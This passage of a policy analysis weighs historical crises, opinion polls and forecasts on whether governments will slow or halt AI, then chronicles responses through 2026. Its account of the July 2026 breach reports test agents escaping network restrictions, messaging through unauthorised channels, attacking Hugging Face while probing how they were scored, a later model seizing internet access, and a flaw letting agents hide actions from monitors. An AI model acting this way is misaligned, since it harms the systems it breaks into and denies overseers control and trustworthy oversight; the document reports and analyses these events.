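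These cases suggest that the length of a pause depends on who wants it to end and whether they can meet the conditions for ending it. Biologists were eager to resume their experiments and could test whether the precautions worked, whereas few people wanted to clone a human. The powerful AI industry would press for an early end to a pause, but there is no accepted safety test that would justify ending it early. Barnett's worry is therefore strongest for a generic pause, one with no set conditions that developers must meet before they can continue. His range of 10% to 50% is a personal judgement, not derived from the historical cases.

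### Five conditions for an international agreement

Researchers interested in AI warning shots have compared several past crises to find out when they led to international agreements. They identified five conditions:

- An institution already exists that has technical expertise and that rival governments trust enough to negotiate through.
- Investigators can clearly establish what caused the harm.
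- The harm crosses borders, so several countries have a direct interest in preventing it.
- The political incentives of the important countries point in the same direction.
- A technical or legal solution is ready to use.

These are narrower than the criteria for AI warning shots because they concern only agreements between countries. They also give more weight to existing institutions, which matter less when a government acts alone.

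| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly domestic | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Yes | Binding cuts within two years |
| COVID-19 | Weak | Origin disputed | Yes | No | In part | A weak treaty after five years |
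| Sputnik | No | Yes | Feared | No | Only for a race | No limits for ten years |
| 2008 financial crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Shared standards for banks |
| Recombinant DNA | National only | No harm yet | Feared | Among scientists | Yes | No treaty |
| Modified crops in Europe | Yes, in the EU | No harm shown | No | Partly, in Europe | Yes | EU limits and a trade dispute |

The researchers studied only the first four cases in detail, and the marks for the others are looser judgements. The pattern is still fairly clear. Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the 2008 crisis met nearly all the conditions and led to shared rules. Three Mile Island and Sputnik met fewer of them, and countries mostly followed their own interests afterwards.

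The last two cases in the table fit the five conditions less well. Scientists and European governments acted without proof of harm, and neither needed a treaty. The conditions may therefore help predict international agreements but be of little use in predicting whether a single country or profession will restrain itself.

Several of the conditions that helped countries respond to Chernobyl would probably be weak or missing after an AI disaster. No international body has the technical knowledge of AI and the diplomatic standing to match what the IAEA had for nuclear power in 1986. The cause might remain in dispute, for example after an AI-assisted pandemic. The harm could easily cross borders, but that would not give the United States and China the same incentives.

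Solutions are the most promising part, since Scher and colleagues have already drafted an AI treaty. However, their draft comes from a private institute and lacks the official support of the guidelines that became the Chernobyl conventions, which came from the IAEA.

### Whether only a crisis can break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from history, arguing that rapid progress on global rules for AI may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction untenable. The US government wants to protect its AI companies from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' secrets. Other countries worry about whether they will get the technology at all. Better summits will not change these incentives, and international institutions cannot force any of these countries to agree. Regulators also know much less about the systems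 than the companies do.

A crisis might temporarily shift influence from officials who could normally block a decision to agencies with relevant expertise. Wilkinson and colleagues think the result depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether somebody has the accepted authority to act, whether a channel for decisions already exists, and whether enough of the important players benefit from keeping the new rules.

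The test cases are the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017. WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations. A researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address that the program checked. Britain later strengthened its central arrangements for cyber emergencies, but little new international governance followed, because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure.

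On this view, an AI crisis would be most likely to lead to international cooperation if it affected all the major powers equally and occurred in a sector such as finance, where experts already have authority and officials already know each other. Cooperation would be least likely if the cause were disputed and there were somebody to blame, as with COVID-19. This gives reason to doubt that a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would lead to a treaty, as some people expect.

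Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft agreements ready. They point to a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. A US-led draft had been available for years before enough countries were willing to adopt it. They also recommend that governments agree in advance which AI risks are unacceptable, set up emergency lines between officials, and give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis. Some of these steps could reduce the need for a crisis by giving governments practice in dealing with each other.

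They argue convincingly that acting now is difficult, but their argument supports a halt less than advocates of restraint might hope. They deliberately do not say what good rules would be, and they count people who want governance to speed up AI as supporters of governance. A crisis could meet all their conditions and still produce an agreement much like the treaties after Chernobyl, in which the parties share information about faulty systems while companies continue to build more powerful ones.

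Governments have sometimes restricted dangerous technology without a crisis to prompt them. They agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica and in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. These examples are only partly reassuring, because the countries gave up things they did not yet have or did not badly need. Companies already make money from AI and armies already use it, so a government that restricted it would have to give up something it values now.

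### How far the history applies to AI

Eight cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. Chernobyl, for instance, involved an experienced institution, a clear cause and harm across borders. Nobody can tell from that one accident whether the treaties would have followed if one of these had been missing.

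People also judge whether the conditions were met after they know the result, and a condition that forecasters can recognise only after an agreement won't help them predict one. Political alignment is especially easy to find once governments have signed. In April 1986 the Soviet Union was hiding the Chernobyl disaster from its Cold War rivals, and few observers would have described the two sides as aligned.

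Relying on famous cases also makes crises look more influential than they are. Writers remember Three Mile Island because it had large political effects, and they forget the deadlier accidents that did not. A list of famous crises also leaves out dangers that people dealt with quietly. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) asks why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls, and whether this was due to luck or deliberate precautions. To the extent that precautions were responsible, such a list omits some of the best examples of restraint.

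AI also develops faster than most of these technologies. Reactors take years to build, so a seven-month inquiry into Three Mile Island did little harm. Thirteen years passed between the scientific warning about ozone and a treaty. In that time, even the lowest limit in the proposed AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would go out of date.

More money and military power are also at stake with advanced AI than in these cases. CFCs were useful, but they were a small part of the chemical industry, and companies could replace them. In several of these cases, people gave up an activity when they could get most of what they wanted another way. Nuclear powers tested underground, biologists used weakened bacteria, and European farmers imported their feed. A government that wants military dominance would have no equally good substitute for superintelligence, although existing AI might be enough for one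 that mainly wants economic growth.

The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to the political response. COVID-19 is a clear counterexample to the belief that a large enough disaster will force governments to act, and Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry's rules even though the accident was physically minor. Because one clear counterexample can disprove a general rule, these lessons do not depend on having many cases or on AI being similar to a reactor.

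There is also direct evidence that preparation helps, because the IAEA saved time in 1986 by drawing on its earlier guidelines. A prepared treaty on AI might still not pass, but an unprepared one would almost certainly take longer.

The measures that governments adopted within months mostly required countries to share information or help each other, while those that limited a profitable activity took years. After an AI disaster, the most likely international agreement within six months would be a duty to report future disasters.

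## Opinion polls and expert forecasts

The historical cases involve other technologies, but polls can measure what people think of AI now, and forecasters can estimate what governments will do about it. Polls are easy to misread because the same person might worry about AI, want a regulator, oppose a halt, and disregard all of this when voting. Each of these responses makes a different pathway more likely.

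### What people worry about

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

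Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that many of them see AI as part of an economic system that already works against them. If so, a backlash against AI could grow because of high prices or distrust of government, and fade if those problems eased, regardless of AI's own effects.

Americans seem to worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 American workers, only 32% thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. The two polls asked different questions, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, Sterri and Skjelbred's pathway to a ban depends on workers expecting to lose their own jobs, and most of the workers Pew surveyed did not expect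 AI even to reduce their opportunities.

Many Europeans like AI at work but also want limits on it. In a 2025 survey by the European Union's Eurobarometer, more than 60% viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively and more than 70% thought they improved productivity. Yet 84% wanted them managed carefully to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than Americans. This may be why they are less hostile to AI, which would fit the idea that protecting workers well reduces demand for a halt.

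It is unclear whether fear of losing control of AI is growing or shrinking, so the trend cannot support a prediction. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady, with about 60% of people concerned in various polls, including Seismic's. But according to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, the Seismic survey found that concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so the 67% probably comes from an earlier poll that may have worded the question differently.

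### Support for rules and for slower development

Public support for AI regulation is high in the United States and Britain. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In Britain, 89% want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. Both results come from *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, which also reports that 84% of the British public worry that their government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety.

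Gallup's result is stronger evidence of support for AI rules than a plain question about rules would provide, because Gallup told respondents that the rules could slow AI progress. But slower progress is a small sacrifice for someone who never wanted faster AI. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so people who fear only identity theft could agree with it.

Losing a lead to China would be a more serious drawback. Suppose a third of the supporters in Gallup's poll changed their minds when the question mentioned it. Support would drop from 80% to 53%. If half of them did, it would drop to 40%. These fractions are hypothetical, but opponents of any serious limit would bring up China immediately, so polls that include that argument are a much better guide to what voters would accept.

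People can want rules for AI without wanting its development to slow down or stop. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts whether development should pause, slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate. Voters were significantly more likely than experts to want it to slow down or pause. They also rated the dangers of AI as more likely and more harmful than experts did. Both groups considered catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse.

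The wording probably favoured restraint. The question, "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?", mentions none of AI's benefits, and the survey also asked people to rate 18 possible harms. The experts may not be typical, because the researchers invited 8,000 people who had published at the leading machine learning conferences and only 1.5% took part. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, when AI was far less capable than it is now.

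More than half of the voters and more than half of the experts wanted international bodies, treaties and non-governmental organisations to manage the risks. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts would leave this to technology companies. The voters were more wary than the experts of leaving it to national governments. This is a difficulty for advocates of a halt, because national governments would have to sign any treaty and enforce it at home.

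Opposition to AI is strongest when it concerns a particular place. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Like the local votes on data centres, this result reflects opposition to having them nearby more than support for slower AI research.

### How much AI matters to voters

Seismic found that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, AI still barely appears in most polls about which issues matter most, but the number of people who name it unprompted is rising fast.

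These rankings may understate AI's political importance. A father who fears that his daughter will never find an office job would probably name unemployment as his main concern, even if he blames AI for it. Politicians could win his vote with a policy on AI even though he never mentioned AI to a pollster. But because his main concern is jobs, he might also be satisfied with a jobs policy that did nothing to slow AI development.

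Internet searches are a rougher measure of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several famous open letters and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until they rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots. This suggests that a few tragedies interested the public in regulation more than years of expert warnings had. But people also search for a phrase because it is in the news, and the interest may not last.

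### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three on each theme. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary survey they could rate every message highly.

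Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality.

The method ranks messages but does not measure how persuasive each one is, so even the top message might persuade almost nobody. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. People also sometimes misjudge what would make them sign a petition. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, because they thought retraining was their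 own responsibility.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and it recorded how willing they then were to act. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* gives some of the scores on the trial's index of mobilisation:

| Harm that people read about | Score |
|---|---|
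| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These are index scores, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes only a few seconds. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Participants were also more willing to act if the harm was happening now, or if it affected people they felt responsible for.

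Both studies found that messages about extinction move people least, and this is fairly convincing because they used different methods in different countries. Jobs did best as a theme in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain. This may be partly because the American test had no environmental theme, which did better than jobs in Britain. The American test also did not include loss of control as a separate theme. In Seismic's survey, 70% of people wanted humans to keep control of decisions, so a message about keeping people in charge might do better than one about extinction.

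Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything they have experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did affect public opinion and policy. The researchers respond that viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages could become more effective after a disaster that gave people something to compare extinction with.

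Contrary to a common objection, warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from more immediate problems. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. However, this also means that people can become more worried without taking action.

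A message that fails with most voters may still persuade legislators, especially if someone has an hour to explain it to them. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a three-person team at ControlAI used arguments about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

Even good conversations change opinion only slightly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites research by Broockman and Kalla on deep canvassing, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with campaigners shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. If a population were evenly split and its opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move about 3% of people to the other side. That might decide a close vote, but campaigners would have to reach everyone to achieve it.

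### Whether support turns into votes or law

Governments often don't adopt popular policies. The best-known study of how US policy responds to public opinion covered nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did, once the researchers accounted for the preferences of rich people and organised interests. If that pattern holds, Gallup's 80% would have little effect on policy.

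The usual reply is that this describes politics when few people are paying attention. Lobbyists have most influence over technical subjects that voters ignore, and less over subjects that can decide an election. Trippenbach and colleagues add that researchers have credited nearly 300 interest groups in the United States with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. But many groups fail, and we can't tell how often from a list of successes. Gun control is a difficult case for the argument that public attention weakens lobbyists, because Congress has done little about it despite enormous public attention.

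A successful campaign, such as one by Futerman's broad coalition, might also win only a child-safety law. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* argues that even a narrow law can establish testing, incident reporting or an independent inspector, which could later be useful against larger risks. Britain's Online Safety Act began with concern about children and grew into a broad system that ministers can extend. The essay concedes that the overlap with frontier AI is its least proven claim. Like other limits on products, a child-safety law might not cover models that companies use only for their own research.

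Few politicians have discussed the most extreme risks. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Their number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. If this continued, every member would have done so in less than two years, but discussing a risk does not commit them to anything. The essay counts only about three members who push for safety even when it is to their disadvantage.

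The lack of political support has become a main concern among people who work on AI safety. AI safety leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. The survey is useful evidence of what these leaders think is missing, but much weaker evidence that advocacy will work, because they can consider something urgent without expecting it to succeed.

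### Why a warning shot can raise one estimate and lower another

Forecasters can estimate directly how events would change the danger, without asking what voters want. One forecasting project brought together sceptics and people who were already worried about AI, and asked about escalating warning shots, which would kill many people or do a great deal of damage. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was lower if such warnings occurred.

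A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises forecasters' estimates of the risk, but it may also cause governments to act, which lowers them. A sceptic learns much more about the danger from the event than someone who already believes AI is dangerous, who mostly notices the government response.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, and can cause a catastrophe only if it is hard to control. If it is hard to control, there is a 50% chance of a warning shot. The chance of catastrophe is then 30% after a warning shot, because governments respond, and 50% without one. If AI is easy to control, there is only a 5% chance of something that looks like a warning shot.

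| | Thinks AI is hard to control | Chance of catastrophe before a warning shot | Chance of catastrophe after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Worried person | 90% | 36% | 30% |

The sceptic and the worried person agree completely about how governments would behave, but the event moves their estimates in opposite directions. The sceptic becomes five times as worried because the event raises their estimate of the chance that AI is hard to control from 5% to about 34%. The worried person was already almost sure that AI is hard to control, so the response from governments matters more and their estimate falls.

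The worried person's estimate falls only if the response is good enough. If governments did nothing, or used the event as a reason to race, that estimate would rise too. A separate exercise asked AI experts about a warning shot in which AI took administrative power away from people without necessarily killing anyone. Their answers did not show the fall in risk that some readers had expected. The organisers suggested that the experts might doubt that such an event would provoke a useful reaction, or think it would be particularly hard to recover from. They also warned against relying on the result, because only four to six experts had answered each question. The public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold have carried versions of the same question.

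These results fit the earlier criteria for warning shots, which gave more weight to visible, sudden harm than to a slow loss of authority. They also show that a change in someone's estimate of doom is not enough to tell whether they expect a strong policy response. Forecasters would have to estimate separately how dangerous AI would seem after the event and what governments would do about it.

### What political will might be worth

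In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how the risk of an AI takeover depends on how hard people try to prevent it. He put the risk at 7% in Plan A, where governments enforce a strong international agreement that slows AI development. In Plan D, which he considers close to the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures into practice, and he put the risk at about 45%. In Plan E, where almost nobody tries, he put it at 75%.

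He has since become less optimistic about Plan A. For *AI 2040*, he estimated a 19% risk of takeover under Plan A, up from 7%, while Plan D remains at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore remove 58% of the risk, instead of 84%. The 7% figure required an almost ideal version of the agreement.

The other *AI 2040* writers disagree mostly about what happens without an agreement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide that a consultant wrote with the help of AI, collects their estimates from the supplements to the scenario. Their estimates of the risk of takeover range from 19% to 30% under Plan A, and from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D, a race at nearly full speed.

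This affects how valuable political work appears. Suppose a campaign made Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely. On Greenblatt's numbers, the overall risk of takeover would fall by 2.6 points. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, puts the risk at 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D, which gives a fall of 4.7 points. Both would consider such a campaign enormously valuable, but Greenblatt has more reason than Lifland to spend time on technical work that would help even without an agreement.

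Smaller steps might achieve much of the benefit. In Plan C, there is no treaty, but the leading company uses part of its lead for safety. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover in the story's version of Plan C at about 20%, almost the same as his figure for Plan A. The two figures may assume different levels of competence, so he may still think a treaty would reduce the risk. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the Plan C risk at about 70%, which suggests that they and Greenblatt disagree about whether a few months of caution would be enough. That is a technical question, and polls cannot settle it.

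These estimates are all conditional, so they can mislead in the same way as the warning-shot forecasts. Governments that agree to Plan A would probably govern better in other ways too, and they might have agreed because something frightened them into it. So part of the difference between 19% and 45% could come from the kind of world that adopts a plan rather than from the plan itself. Lifland limits this problem by assuming that governments attempt each plan from early 2029. He also says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers.

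### How likely the pathways are

The AI Futures Project called Plan A plausible enough to aim for, and its writers gave the plan "or something like it" a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Hamamoto gives a range of 3% to 15% across five of the writers. The two ranges may differ because "something like it" covers more outcomes, or because they date from different months. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

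All five consider Plan D the most likely outcome. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. The four who put it below 50% therefore expect somebody to slow down at least a little.

They did not estimate the chance of an indefinite halt separately. They included it in "other", along with everything else that fits none of the five listed plans. The lowest estimates for those plans add up to 54%, so no writer can have given "other" more than 46%. Larsen can have given it at most 21%. The chance of a halt could be far below either figure, since "other" includes more than a halt.

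Plan A would be harder to achieve on the timeline Kokotajlo expects. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but in the scenario the United States does not propose the agreement until 2029. His estimate implies about an even chance that the automation he wants to slow down will arrive before the proposal.

An essay arguing that AGI was very unlikely by 2043 contains one of the few estimates of the chance that an economic shock delays AGI. It assumes that severe depressions happen about once every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance of one in 20 years. It also assumes that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043 by discouraging investment, which brings the overall chance to 5%. Because this estimate relies on the general history of depressions, it does not account for the possibility of an AI boom causing the crash.

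The table lists the estimates for whole pathways. The last column gives Lifland's figures for the chance of an AI takeover if governments or companies attempt the plan.

| Pathway, as defined by the forecaster | Chance that it happens | Forecaster and date | Chance of takeover if tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: a verified international slowdown with fully transparent research | 3–15% | Five *AI 2040* writers, in Hamamoto, October 2026 | 28% |
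| Plan A "or something like it" | 5–20% | *AI 2040* writers, in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026 | |
| Plan B: the US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the larger lead on safety | 8–15% | The same five writers, October 2026 | 50% |
| Plan C+: domestic regulation slows AI by at least two months, without sabotage | 8–25% | The same five writers, October 2026 | 55% |
| Plan C: the leading company slows down by at least a month, without domestic regulation | 10–20% | The same five writers, October 2026 | 60% |
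| Plan D: a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources spent on safety | 25–50% | The same five writers, October 2026 | 75% |
| Plan S: a halt to frontier progress for at least a few years | No separate estimate | Counted under "other" | |
| Legal restrictions with no fixed end date delay the spread of advanced AI by at least ten years | 10–50% | Matthew Barnett, 2023 | |
| A severe depression delays AGI beyond 2043 | About 5% | Essay on AGI by 2043 | |

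Matthew Barnett's range looks much more favourable to restraint than the figures for Plan A, but his definition is broader. It has no deadline and does not require the United States and China to agree. The table omits Klee's 2% because it is his estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive by 2043, and he did not say how much of the remaining 98% depends on a public backlash.

None of these forecasters estimated the chance of a halt being triggered by a particular event, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, unemployment reaching 10%, or most voters coming to fear extinction. They also didn't estimate the chance of successful adaptation, which would be hard to define because people would have to agree on how much harm a society can suffer and still count as having adapted.

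## How governments, companies and the public have responded so far

People have had four years to respond to advanced AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their responses can now be compared with the forecasts. Until the summer of 2026, these were mostly warnings, voluntary promises and disclosure laws. Responses came faster after OpenAI lost control of some of its own agents.

### From the pause letter to the Paris summit

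In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed them to very little, but Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release.

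This agreement soon weakened. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. At the Paris summit the next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. They got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of both companies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

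Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources into safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

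A second incident followed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI reacted much faster this time and stopped training its most capable models that day. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments, then used its strongest models to try to break out of them. The models succeeded several times, reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI fixed these problems and concluded that agents had no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors.

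The condition for resuming was sensible, but OpenAI set it and judged for itself whether it had been met. The public found out on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had published a separate pilot review the day before. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

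On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling a release costs a company revenue, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But it limited public use of the model, and OpenAI remained free to train a successor.

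### An argument inside the industry

In September 2026 many people in the AI industry supported an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the signatories wanted the US government to lead in creating an international regulator to slow AI down. The letter asked governments to slow all companies together, whereas the 2023 letter had asked companies to stop voluntarily. A collective slowdown answers the objection that a company that stops alone only loses its lead.

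Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes his plan. Leading companies would give independent evaluators continuous access, with offices, badges and company laptops. The companies would then coordinate with the help of democratic governments, which would also seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving evaluators this access, which is the only part of the plan that a company can carry out alone.

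OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing and wanted progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be", but he said that it would remain rapid and that pacing did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

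The companies' support warrants caution. A coordinated slowdown would protect whoever was ahead when it began, and large companies can afford audits that a new competitor may be unable to pay for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors to a political network that campaigned for light regulation while his company was asking for mandatory rules. But Anthropic's promise in late November to delay its next model was a real sacrifice, because it applied whether or not any rival waited.

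### Washington's inquiry and accord

In the second week of September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. An inquiry can force a company to explain itself and inform legislation, but it does not restrict anyone.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. These commitments are voluntary and nobody can enforce them in court. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules.

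The accord did not lead directly to anything stronger. A week later, Rao (2026) wrote in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that demands for regulation were increasing while the White House showed little interest.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced their own arrangement on 25 and 26 September, after Xi Jinping visited the White House. They agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Reporters compared the channel to Cold War hotlines. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments'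 statements, and the Chinese one refers simply to "AI".

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list slower development among the aims.

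Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The scope of the agreement is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave a great deal to machines. It is also unclear whether officials held a formal session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen.

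Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is close to what treaty advocates want to hear from Beijing. But on the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

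The two countries also continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

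### How long the responses took

OpenAI announced its first pause 38 days after the attack began on 11 July. Counting from the same date, the Senate inquiry and the first bill to ban superintelligence came after about two months, Amodei's essay after 63 days, the agreement with China after 76 days and the White House accord after 80. By early December, almost 21 weeks after the breach, no national government appears to have passed a binding law in response.

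Governments took 153 days after Chernobyl to adopt two treaties, so this record is not unusually slow. The incident channel resembles the treaty on reporting accidents, but it is a political promise rather than a legally binding agreement, and two governments could quietly drop it.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured from. Few people knew the scale of the breach until 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports. Amodei's essay followed 17 days later, and the accord 34 days later. People may have responded fairly quickly once they knew, and a law requiring faster disclosure could have brought the response forward by several weeks.

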